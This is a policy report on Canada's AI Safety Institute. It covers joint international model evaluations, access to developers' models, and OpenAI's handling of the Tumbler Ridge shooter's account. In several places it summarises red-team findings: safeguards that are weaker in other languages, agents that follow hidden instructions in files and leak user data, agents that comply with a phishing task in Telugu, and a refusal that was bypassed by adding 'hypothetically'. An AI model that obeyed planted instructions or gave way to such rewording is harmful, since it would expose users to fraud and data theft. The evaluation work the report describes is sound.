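Finding the right person may take a while, because applicants needed recent experience leading a technical team and testing AI models, and had to work well in English and French. The NRC does not appear to have announced an appointment. If it needs about a year to build a team, as Amii did, a lead who started in autumn 2026 would have one by autumn 2027, when about two of CAISI's original five years would remain.

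### The Network and its first test

Canada joined the international exercises through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. In its mission statement, issued nine days after CAISI was launched, the network described its members as technical organisations (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

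The group has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It is still active and has all ten members, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which describes a meeting in Seoul that year. The United States remains a member but took part in neither of the exercises Canada joined.

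The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported that American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks in a pilot exercise in October and November 2024. Canada did not run any of the tests. The teams knew that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but used them to find out how well three governments could run the same test together.

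| Exercise | First published | Models tested | Who ran the main tests | Canada's part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot | November 2024 | One open model | US, UK, Singapore | None in the testing |
| Languages | February 2025 | Two open models | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia | Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu |
| Agents: fraud and data leaks | July 2025 | One closed model, one open | Singapore, with variations by France and Korea | Farsi and Telugu, plus a small test of a safety filter |
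| Agents: cybersecurity | July 2025 | Two open models | UK, European Union, Australia | Part of the analysis |

### Do safeguards work in other languages?

A chatbot that refuses a harmful request in English may not refuse it in Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ten languages with Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The full set of 699 prompts had 251 jailbreaks (attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions), 148 prompts about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime.

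Singapore gave the prompts to both models. A third model then classified each answer by whether it was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal. Native speakers at the participating institutes judged the same answers, and their judgments took precedence wherever they differed from the third model's.

People found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable, averaged across languages, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Vij and colleagues did not say which model was which. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, though within about 10 to 15 per cent. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest, with only about half of answers acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one of the models. On privacy, however, results in English were as much as 14 per cent below those in the best other language.

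The judging model's ratings differed from people's on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 8.9 per cent in Farsi. Most often, the chatbot had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the judging model had rated the answer safe because of the warning. These differences matter to a small institute because automatic judging is the obvious way to test more with few staff.

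The Canadian team machine-translated prompts into Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, had native speakers check the translations, judged the models' answers and wrote a chapter on each language. It used 148 prompts in Cantonese and 248 in Farsi, and left out the jailbreak set in both. The models did worst on jailbreaks, so their overall safety in these two languages cannot fairly be compared with their safety in French, which had the full set.

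The team compared 496 Farsi answers with their English equivalents. In 21 cases, about 4 per cent, the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one was not. When a user asked what to do about a neighbour making unlicensed guns, for example, the English answer was to avoid contact and tell the authorities, while the Farsi answer included talking to the neighbour directly. The judging model missed all of these problems.

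In the Cantonese tests, the models rarely replied in Cantonese. One replied entirely in English half of the time and entirely in Mandarin 42 per cent of the time. The team also found that some test questions made no sense in Canada. T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, for example, has been out of copyright there since 2016, so a user who wants the full text is not asking for anything illegal. An evaluator in another country could easily miss this, which is a good reason for Canada to have its own evaluators even if it borrows most of its tests.

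A more basic problem in Telugu was that some answers were so garbled that they counted as harmless, so a model can look safe because it didn't understand the question. Only one native speaker judged the Telugu and Farsi answers, and Vij and colleagues based their results on a single run per language, so the examples are more useful than the percentages.

### Fraud, data leaks and hacking by AI agents

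The next exercise tested AI agents. It was meant more to improve testing methods than to rank models, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. The agents used simulated tools, so no real money or data moved. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful and the agent had to refuse. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file contained a hidden instruction that the agent had to ignore, such as to send the user's private data to a stranger. A few dozen tasks were innocent but risky. For example, two people in the address book had the same name, and the agent was supposed to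 ask which one the user meant.

The larger, closed model behaved safely in 46 per cent of tasks on average, and the smaller, open one in 23 per cent. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or couldn't operate its tools, so these low scores do not measure danger alone. In English, about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out.

In Farsi, the larger model passed 47.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 57.1 per cent in English. The Canadian team found that the agents often began harmful tasks in both languages but finished them more often in English, because they had trouble with the Farsi tools. The team therefore expects agents to become more dangerous in Farsi as they become more fluent. The models tested are now old, so the NRC could check this prediction by giving the same tasks to newer ones.

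The larger model's gap between Telugu and English was about 25 percentage points. One task was to pose as the Kenyan telephone company Safaricom and send a customer to a fake page for changing a payment PIN. Both agents refused in English but complied in Telugu.

The Canadian team also tried a small filter model, Granite Guardian, that looks for harmful prompts before they reach the agent. It flagged 99 to 100 per cent of the fraud prompts and 96.5 per cent of the prompts about sensitive information in both languages. The team thought such a filter could add a useful layer of protection, but it may also flag many innocent requests. In about 50 of the 79 tasks on sensitive information, the user had innocent aims. If the 96.5 per cent refers to the whole set, the filter flagged around 76 tasks, including at least 47 of those 50. A company that used it would then block nearly all of its honest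 customers on tasks like these. Seah and colleagues do not report how often the filter flagged innocent requests, so its value is unclear.

In the cybersecurity part, British, European and Australian teams gave two open models 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. Canada, Kenya and Korea helped analyse the results. Letting the agents process 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt instead of 2.5 million led to almost no extra successes. The agents also ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the puzzles they failed, so the scores may understate what they could do.

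Analysing those records was useful training for a country that plans its own laboratory. A new team can easily conclude that a model is harmless when the test is broken. It can also make mistakes in the write-up. For example, Seah and colleagues report in their analysis that one model did worse when they made its answers more random, but in their summary they attribute the decline to the other model.

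### What Canada can test for itself

These exercises tested only models that developers had already released. The open models were free to download. Seah and colleagues do not mention any special arrangement for the closed ones, so the testers probably used them as any paying customer would.

| Task | Evidence that the Canadian government can do it |
| --- | --- |
| Adapt a test to Cantonese, Farsi or Telugu and judge the answers | Published results in one or two exercises |
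| Analyse records of what agents did | Shared work on the cybersecurity exercise |
| Run a small open model on a set of prompts | The test of the safety filter |
| Run a full evaluation of a large model | None from these exercises |
| Test a model before its release | None from these exercises |

The 13 projects include work on evaluations, and some of it may be finished but confidential. Based on public information, Canada can judge a model's answers well in a few languages but depends on others to run the main tests.

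The cost of computing probably didn't hold Canada back. A model's weights usually take up about two bytes per parameter, so Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, needs 54 gigabytes of memory and fits on one 80-gigabyte processor. Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes, or eleven such processors, which a research agency could still afford. Testing one model on the hacking puzzles at one setting could use at most about 3 billion tokens, which would cost C$30,000 at C$10 per million tokens.

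Staffing and how the countries divided the work are more likely explanations. Japan and Australia made their own test runs in the language exercise, and France and Korea tried variations in the agent exercise. Australia also relied on experts from universities, research institutes and private companies. A government can evidently run a test with outside help, provided that someone in government organises it.

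### The research agenda on synthetic content

Canada has a more prominent role in work on synthetic content, which it co-leads with Australia. The Network published the two countries' research agenda in July 2025. An agenda sets out questions for others to study, so it adds to what a government can do only if someone funds the research.

The NRC has a project on detecting deepfakes, and CIFAR funds a team that is building a tool for courts. Synthetic content is also a practical research topic for a country without special access to frontier models, because researchers can collect fakes from the internet or make them with public software. The drawback is that Canada's strongest contribution abroad concerns a risk that researchers can study with little knowledge of unreleased models.

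### What evaluators should publish

In a post of 8 July 2026, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) advises evaluators to be as open as they safely can. It recommends that they explain why they ran a test, how they measured the results, which version and settings of the model they used, how uncertain the results are, and what ties they have to the developer. To follow the last recommendation, CAISI would have to mention the federal investment in Cohere whenever it published a test of a Cohere model.

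The advice on uncertainty is the most practical part. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, its true success rate on similar questions could plausibly be from 74 to 89 per cent. Another model that gets 87 right may therefore be no better.

The same calculation applies to Canada's own results. On 156 tasks, the larger agent scored 57.1 per cent in English, with a range of about 49 to 65 per cent, and 47.4 per cent in Farsi, with a range of about 40 to 55 per cent. The ranges overlap, so chance could explain the gap between the two languages. Comparing the results task by task would be more precise, since the tasks were the same. The 25-point gap in Telugu is too large to attribute to chance.

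CAISI recommends keeping three kinds of material out of public view:

- questions about weapons or cyberattacks that would teach a reader how to carry them out
- methods that get past a model's safeguards
- a large share of any test set, because developers may train new models on published questions and so make the test worthless

Trusted governments and the developer may still receive the sensitive details. CAISI also suggests that bodies such as the Network's members should look after secret test questions. This would be a useful job for the NRC's laboratory, since the work needs care and continuity more than a large budget.

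This advice is voluntary, and the institutes did not follow all of it in their joint exercises. They put the questions from the language exercise online, where developers can train on them. They also concealed which scores belonged to which model, and in the agent exercise they did not name the models. This anonymity lets the institutes compare methods without embarrassing a company, but it prevents others from checking the results.

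The Network published broader guidance later that month in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute says the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, get a model to perform at its best and find faults in a test. The French institute added advice for evaluators with limited resources, which would be a good starting point for the NRC's new laboratory. It recommends first deciding which decision a test will inform, then starting small.

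### Agreements with Australia, Korea and the United Kingdom

Canada has also signed agreements with three Network members. They promise more cooperation than they have yet visibly produced.

| Partner | Firm commitments | What the partners will only explore | What they have already done together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | Terms not summarised on CAISI's page | Not stated | Synthetic-content agenda, two joint exercises |
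| Republic of Korea | Exchange information, consult regularly, support common standards | New tools and methods for testing | Two joint exercises |
| United Kingdom | Share information, hold regular technical exchanges, work on standards | Staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations | Two joint exercises, joint funding of alignment research |

CAISI's page gives only the title of the memorandum with Australia. Canada and Australia have worked together more visibly than the other pairs, but through the Network, and it is hard to tell what the memorandum added.

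Under the agreement with Korea, dated 8 July 2026, the two institutes will exchange information about risks, tools and evaluations, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). The announcement includes no budget, staff exchange or date for a joint test. Canada could still learn a good deal from the agreement, because the Korean institute has done hands-on testing for which Canada has no published equivalent. For the agent exercise, the Korean institute ran models of different sizes five times each and found that larger ones were generally safer, with one exception that it could not explain.

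Canada's most extensive agreement is with the UK. The two countries first announced a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024 and renewed it in October 2026. The Cabinet Office wrote that the two governments will hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to test them. They will also share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that links them with Australia, New Zealand and the United States. They promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. In June 2026, the Five Eyes partners jointly called on organisations to act on cyber risks from AI, but this was a public warning rather than a joint test.

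The National Research Council of Canada (NRC) asked candidates for its laboratory post to hold Reliability Status, the federal government's basic level of screening. It involves a check of the past five years and does not give access to classified information. Unless the NRC arranges a higher clearance, the person in charge of Canada's tests could not read a classified British report on the models in question, and someone in Ottawa would have to pass on whatever the rules allowed.

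Staff exchanges might help Canada more than any report. A researcher who spent six months in London could learn how the British institute sets up tests, notices when they have gone wrong and explains the results to ministers. Much of that is hard to learn from a manual. But sending one person would take away a tenth of the known Canadian team, and she would need a laboratory to work in when she returned.

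## Access to developers' models and safety information

CAISI has no publicly known pre-deployment access to any developer's model. In March 2026, after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, AI minister Evan Solomon asked the institute for advice on OpenAI. It does not appear to have published any findings. The federal government gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a restricted model, in June 2026, but through its cyber security centre rather than CAISI.

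### What each kind of access reveals

Testers with only public access use the same chatbot or paid API as any customer. They can measure how the product responds to ordinary users, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. They can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model's training or from a separate filter that screens the prompt first, and the developer can change either one without telling them. The developer may also ban them, because an evaluator who repeatedly asks about shootings looks much like a dangerous user.

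With the safeguards off, a researcher can measure what the model is able to do. Suppose she asks 100 questions about breaking into a computer network. The public version refuses 95 and answers the other 5 correctly, while a version without safeguards answers 70 correctly. An attacker who got past the safeguards would then gain a lot. If the version without safeguards also answered only 5 correctly, a safeguard failure would matter much less. Testing only the public version would give the same result in both cases.

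Only the developer can provide a version of a closed model without refusals. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train the refusals out of an open model. The NRC could test an open model this way now, without a special agreement.

When testers get access to a model before its launch, the developer has time to act on what they find. If they receive the model a month early and find a serious fault in the second week, the developer has about two weeks to repair it or postpone the launch. If they found the same fault two weeks after the launch, millions of people might already be using the model. The released version may differ from the one they tested, so they should repeat the most important tests after the launch.

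Internal documents cover things that an auditor can't reliably learn by prompting a model, such as when a company bans a user, when it calls the police and what its own tests found. They show what employees are supposed to do, but an auditor also needs records of individual cases to find out what employees actually did.

A developer can combine these kinds of access in any way. For example, it might provide a new model early but with every safeguard on, or an old model with no safeguards. Readers therefore learn little from a minister's announcement of "access" unless it specifies the model version, the timing and the permitted use.

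| Access | What a tester can learn | Canada's position by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public interface | How the product treats ordinary users | Government researchers have helped test released models |
| Safeguards off | What the model can do if its safeguards fail | Possible with open models; no known case with a closed one |
| Pre-deployment access | Which faults the developer should fix before launch | No known case at CAISI or the NRC |
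| Internal documents | How the developer handles dangerous users and what its own tests found | OpenAI's safety protocols, on terms still under discussion in late April 2026 |

A year after CAISI's launch, the briefing note from ISED mentioned new partnerships with AI companies but not early access.

### OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge

The shooter killed eight people on 10 February 2026. Ten days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after flagging posts that included scenarios of gun violence. Employees had considered alerting the authorities, but OpenAI said the posts did not meet its threshold for telling police, according to insauga's *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. shooting incident, minister says* (2026). Solomon met senior OpenAI staff on 24 February and complained afterwards that they had presented no substantial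 new safety measures, as Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reports.

Two days later OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Solomon. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning" that would justify telling police. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account to police. OpenAI had discovered the shooter's second account only after her name became public. O'Leary offered to work with the Canadian government on the referral criteria, but did not mention CAISI or offer any access for testing.

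After meeting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Solomon said on 4 March that he would ask CAISI to examine the company's model and give his office technical advice, according to Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026). The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* instead describes CAISI's task as assessing OpenAI's new safety protocols.

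A test of the model would show how ChatGPT responds to someone who is planning violence, while a review of the protocols would show when OpenAI bans such a person or calls the police. Since the software had flagged the account and people had decided not to refer it to the police, testing the model could not have explained that decision. Marc Miller, the culture minister, called the failure "fundamentally a human error". The protocols were therefore worth asking for, although reviewing a company's procedures has little in common with the research that CAISI mostly funds.

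On 10 April Solomon said that CAISI had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was working on a report. "We will get accountability," he promised, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). On 30 April, 57 days after the meeting with Altman, he said that CAISI was still working out "the parameters of exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI", including sensitive information about algorithms, as Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* reports.

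The two statements are compatible if CAISI already had the written policies and was negotiating over technical details. Otherwise, Solomon's April statement was premature. In either case, eight weeks after his request, CAISI was still discussing what it would receive.

It is unclear whether CAISI ever finished the report. It may have given the minister confidential advice, which is all that his original request required. But the public learned the most about the case from a magazine, Mother Jones. On 25 September, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) called the magazine's article of the previous day the first public description of what was in the shooter's two accounts. Before that article, people knew little more than that OpenAI had banned one account and that she had used another.

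According to Mother Jones, ChatGPT refused one of her requests for an attack scenario but complied after she added the word "hypothetically". CAISI could have looked for this weakness through the public interface without waiting for OpenAI's documents. Finding out exactly what had gone wrong would have been harder, because the tester would have needed the conversations and the version of ChatGPT that the shooter used, which OpenAI may have changed several times since. OpenAI gave the second account to the police, but there is no public sign that CAISI saw it.

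CAISI would also have needed case records to judge OpenAI's new threshold. To take invented figures, suppose that OpenAI's reviewers look at 10,000 flagged accounts a year, 20 of which belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict rule, the reviewers refer 50 accounts to the police, including 5 of the 20. Under a looser rule, they refer 1,000, including 15 of the 20. The looser rule catches ten more attackers, but OpenAI also reports 985 other people to the police instead of 45. CAISI would learn from the protocols which rule OpenAI uses, but it would need a sample of past cases to estimate the real numbers.

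Altman had agreed to apply the new standards to previously flagged cases and report to the RCMP, Canada's federal police, any that OpenAI had missed. A count of the reclassified cases would have been useful evidence for CAISI. OpenAI would not comment on this review to The Logic, though Solomon said Altman had told him it was under way.

Solomon had also said in April that the government must "first see what's in there before we can regulate". The government had not yet decided whether its promised online harms bill would cover chatbots, but by 2 June it had decided to include them. CAISI's advice may have influenced that decision, but nobody outside government can tell without a published report.

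Canada's privacy regulators got a clearer result from OpenAI, but took much longer. After a complaint, the federal, British Columbia, Alberta and Québec regulators began investigating the company in May 2023. They published their findings on 6 May 2026, six days after Solomon said that CAISI was still settling its terms. They found that OpenAI had broken privacy law when it trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, partly by collecting large amounts of personal data from the web without adequate safeguards or valid consent, according to Mondaq's *Canadian Privacy Regulators Publish Findings And Guidance On OpenAI Privacy Compliance*.

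Three years is much too long for a safety problem in a chatbot that people are using now. Still, the privacy case shows that Canadian law can apply to OpenAI even though the company is based in the United States. The regulators concluded that the federal privacy act can cover companies outside Canada. Unlike those regulators, CAISI has no statute to apply.

### The memorandum with Cohere

Cohere should be the easiest developer for CAISI to work with, because it is Canadian and the federal government has invested in it. In its 2025 briefing note, ISED mentions a memorandum of understanding with the company as an example of partnerships for safety research and testing. The note doesn't describe the terms, and neither side appears to have published a test under the agreement.

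To be useful, the memorandum would have to specify which versions of a model CAISI receives, how long before launch, and whether CAISI can publish a bad result without Cohere's consent. Cohere has released the weights of at least one of its models, so CAISI can already test that model in depth. The memorandum would add most if it covered unreleased models, Cohere's own test results or its training data.

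By working with Cohere, staff at the NRC's planned laboratory could also learn to store an unreleased model securely, report a fault to the developer and check whether the repair worked. They would need the same skills if OpenAI or Anthropic ever gave them a model. But testing Cohere's models would teach them little about what American models can do.

### Claude Mythos and the cyber centre

Anthropic announced Mythos in the spring of 2026 and withheld it from the public because it was so good at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, the company let selected organisations use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems. On 2 June it added 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and Solomon confirmed that the Canadian government was taking part, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026).

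Solomon said the access came through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the Communications Security Establishment. He did not mention CAISI, and nothing public suggests that it took part.

The cyber centre is well suited to this work because its staff already protect federal systems and can repair the flaws they find. Anthropic said Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered high or critical in severity, although some industry experts thought fears of uncontrolled hacking were overstated. Anthropic expected other developers to offer similar models within 6 to 12 months, which would end the defenders' head start between December 2026 and June 2027.

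Using Mythos to find flaws is different from evaluating Mythos. If the model reports 200 flaws in a federal system and staff confirm 150, they have 150 flaws to repair and know that three-quarters of the reports are right, but not how many flaws the model missed or how much it would help an attacker. To find out, an evaluator could hide 100 known flaws in a test system, count how many the model finds and see whether it can exploit them without help.

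CAISI or the NRC could design such a test, if Anthropic's terms allowed it and the cyber centre shared its access. The C$2 million that Solomon announced in December for cyber-defence research at CAISI gives them a good reason to work together. It is not public whether the centre had used Mythos on the export control system involved in the apparent attack on the government that autumn.

### American limits on foreign access

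Access to an American model can end quickly. On 26 June 2026, about three weeks after Solomon's announcement, AFP reported that OpenAI was restricting the limited release of a new model to the United States. Anthropic had shut off all access to some models because it could not reliably comply with a restriction on foreign nationals, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). Such a restriction is hard to follow because an internet address shows a user's rough location but not their nationality. The government does not appear to have said whether Canada's use of Mythos was affected.

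Britain had similar trouble that autumn. In September, news reports said that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. In a letter published that month, the UK AI Security Institute wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. If so, the Canadian government did not have it either, though it had access to an earlier Mythos model.

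The British institute was testing the latest models again by October, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said he was very confident that this would continue, but that a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Britain has voluntary agreements with the major developers and a well-established testing institute. Canada would probably have less influence in a similar dispute, particularly since it pulled out of trade talks with the United States in August 2026.

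These limits also weaken the case for relying on Britain's tests. Suppose Canada had its own access to new models, and its access and Britain's each had a 20 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the causes were unrelated, the chance of both failing would be only 4 per cent, so Canada could nearly always use one or the other. If both failed because of the same American decision, that chance would be 20 per cent. Britain could still share its methods and older results, but not tests of a model it had never received.

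Canada can prepare for such a cut-off by being ready to test a model as soon as it goes on sale to Canadians. Canada could not influence the launch, but it would have its own test results within days or weeks. This plan would not work for a model like Mythos, which its developer may keep from the public for months while a few organisations abroad use it.

### The Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026 Canada signed a declaration in which companies promise to let outsiders evaluate their models. Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it too, along with ten companies and four civil society organisations, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere, and the civil society organisations include LawZero.

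BetaKit reported that the governments of the United States and China have not signed, and neither have Google and Meta. The US Treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain and Japan attended the Paris meeting, but none of their countries was on the first list of signatories. The list remains open.

In ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the developers' main promises are to:

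- inform the public about their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks
- make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate those systems
- create ways to shut the systems down
- strengthen their internal oversight

Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm and to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories want better early warning of serious incidents.

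The promise on independent evaluation is the most useful one for CAISI, because OpenAI has signed it and CAISI can cite it the next time it asks the company for a model or a document. But a company might argue that it has kept the promise by hiring a private evaluator it chose. The promise also does not clearly guarantee access before deployment, since an expert who gets a model on launch day can still evaluate it.

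The signatories also agreed to develop common evaluation methods, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. A small institute could then reuse other countries' tests and compare results without running everything itself, but this would not apply to the dangerous tests that evaluators keep secret.

Another commitment is to comply with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. This will have little effect in Canada until the government chooses standards for frontier models and makes someone responsible for overseeing compliance.

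The declaration also seems unlikely to have changed the OpenAI case. The early warnings cover serious incidents such as cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI system. One user's violent conversations probably would not count, even though some OpenAI safety staff had reportedly wanted to alert the police.

The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). BetaKit also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. A public promise still has some force because breaking it would embarrass a company that sells to governments. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised only what they control. If the White House again asked them to withhold a model from foreign testers, the declaration would not oblige it to withdraw the request.

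### The proposed technology stability board

Solomon and Prime Minister Mark Carney want to create an international "technology stability board". It would evaluate models before release to make sure they do what they are supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Solomon discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts on 22 September 2026, the day after Carney signed another international appeal, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

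On 3 December Solomon told reporters that the need for the board had become more urgent. Karadeglija reported that Solomon did not say directly whether governments had agreed to create it.

A board that tested every frontier model before launch would give Canada more safety information than any of its present arrangements, because Canadian officials could see results for models that no developer would submit to Canada alone.

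Carney's model for the board is the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. It cannot impose them, so its members have to carry them out at home. That works reasonably well in finance because the members already have laws and regulators for their banks. A similar AI board could recommend that a company postpone a launch, but a national government would have to make the company comply, and for most frontier models that is the US government.

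The United States therefore matters more than any other possible member. On the day Solomon spoke to the G7 ministers, President Donald Trump repeated at the United Nations that he opposes AI regulation. He has also claimed that calls for regulation come from a conspiracy. Without American support, the board would have to rely on the same voluntary cooperation that CAISI sought from OpenAI.

The proposal also leaves open who would do the testing. The board could hire its own evaluators or divide the work among national institutes, as the international network has done in its joint exercises. In the second case, Canada would have to supply people who can run a full evaluation of a large model.

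## Whether funding outside research builds capacity inside government

Canada's grants have given the government more experts to consult, but there is no public sign that they have given it a team that can test a new model within days. A team of 20 could probably do that for about C$5.6 million a year, which is C$1 million more than the yearly average left for the ISED office and the NRC but less than the C$6 million a year that ISED planned to pay CIFAR.

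### Six parts of the capacity to judge AI

A government that wants to judge frontier AI for itself needs six things, and outsiders can look for evidence of each.

| Part | What to ask |
| --- | --- |
| Staff | Has a government team run a full evaluation and explained why the model passed or failed? |
| Access | Has the team tested a model before its release, or with its safeguards off? |
| Computing power and secure space | Can the team afford long tests and keep its questions and results private? |
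| Speed | How many days pass between receiving a model and reporting on it? |
| Handling of secrets | Can the testers read classified reports, and do developers trust them with unreleased models? |
| A route to decisions | Which decision changed because of a test? |

A government needs skilled testers, access to new models, and ministers who listen to the testers, and a shortage of one can make the others useless. A government without testers learns nothing from a model it receives, and even good testers' reports have no effect if no minister listens. CIFAR's grants add mainly to the supply of skilled people, and only indirectly, because the people they support work for universities.

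Computing power is probably not Canada's worst shortage. At a discussion in Ottawa in June 2026, an AI policy adviser said that nothing would happen if Prime Minister Carney called for a pause in AI development, because Canada lacks the right chips to make such a demand. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports the remark without naming the adviser, as the event's rules required. The adviser may be right about Canada's bargaining power, but testing a model takes far fewer chips than building one, and a closed model tested through its paid interface runs on the developer's own computers.

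Testing this way is convenient, but it gives the developer the test questions. An institute that wants to keep them secret needs either an agreement with the developer or a copy of the model on its own machines. In its June 2026 strategy, the Government of Canada called the country's sovereign computing capacity "nascent" and promised a world-leading supercomputer by 2031. A testing team could manage with a few servers, so it would not need to wait for the supercomputer.

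Whether CAISI's testing influences government decisions is harder to assess. CAISI has advised the minister on OpenAI, but there is no public example of a decision that followed from one of its tests. The June strategy could lead to one, because it includes a "Canada Trusted AI Certification program" to help people identify trustworthy products. Test results would be an obvious basis for deciding which products to certify, but the government did not specify who would do the testing when it promised the program.

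### Arguments for paying researchers outside government

The strongest reason to fund universities is that the experts already work there. BetaKit reported that when Solomon announced new research chairs in May 2026, he said everything downstream, including policy, "depends on strong research and strong talent". Elissa Strome of CIFAR likewise called the research community the foundation of everything else in Canadian AI.

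Ordinary government pay would make it hard to hire these people away. The NRC offered up to about C$168,000 for the head of its planned laboratory. Most offers at the UK AI Security Institute fall between £65,000 and £145,000 (roughly C$118,000 to C$264,000 at C$1.82 to the pound), according to its August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. The British government reaches these sums by adding a technical allowance to the normal salary. At the top level, it adds £70,395 to a base salary of £74,605.

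Even that is far below what AI companies pay. Many of the institute's staff gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Britain has still hired more than 100 technical staff, so a government can attract people if it makes exceptions to its pay rules and offers something a company or university cannot. The job advertisement promises early access to frontier models and direct influence on how governments deal with AI. Canada could copy the allowance quickly but could not yet promise early access.

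Grants also start quickly. CIFAR announced its first ten projects within seven months of CAISI's launch, while the NRC was still looking for a laboratory head after 19 months. This advantage fades over time, because each new round of grants takes months, whereas an established team can begin testing the day a model arrives.

Another argument for funding outside research is independence. A professor can publish a result that reflects badly on Cohere without asking the minister who promotes Canadian AI companies, but a government tester may not be free to do so. The British institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

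But university researchers who are independent of ministers may still depend on developers. They may rely on a company's free credits, and many hope to work in the industry or advise it. Few universities would ask a professor to sell a stake in a developer in return for a C$100,000 grant, but government can set stricter rules for its own staff. Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded the British institute and now chairs it, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined.

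Supporters also note that research grants train people. Catherine Régis, who co-directs the CIFAR programme, told The Logic that Canada needs "solid research to guide policy". In June 2026 the government pledged about 70 more Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, according to BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. Each new Chair is likely to train several students, some of whom could later test models for the government.

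Researchers trained with outside funding can bring their skills into government only if it has jobs for them. Suppose 20 safety researchers finish their fellowships in the same year and six would like to work in the public service. If the NRC has two openings, the other four will go to companies, universities or other countries. Training more people will not help the NRC until it can hire more of them.

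The last argument, from da Mota, is that the next generation of AI systems might cost tens of billions of dollars to develop, so Canada would probably not be home to the next OpenAI. He thought Canada could do more good with its existing strengths, including safety research, verification and evaluation. He also found that CAISI's design had many of the features recommended by experts, including some at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

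His support is weaker evidence for a grants-only approach than it seems. He welcomed a design with two research streams and expected the NRC's stream to include classified projects. He did not suggest that grants could replace government testing. Grants are a cheap way to invent a new test, but officials cannot use the test if nobody in government can run it.

### What grants may fail to provide

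The simplest objection to funding outside research as a way to build government capacity is that researchers who win grants work on their own questions and timetables. The best reply is that good methods, such as Bei Jiang's for rare failures, remain useful after the models they were first tried on are replaced, though someone still has to apply them to the newer models.

Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute as prime minister, made a broader argument for public testing when he told The New York Times that companies should not "mark their own homework" and that democratic institutions should do it instead. This is a good argument against relying on developers, but it does not settle whether a state should test models itself or pay a university to do so. Since 2024, the Canadian government has partly answered that question by accepting that grants were not enough, planning a laboratory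 at the NRC and promising CAISI money for evaluations.

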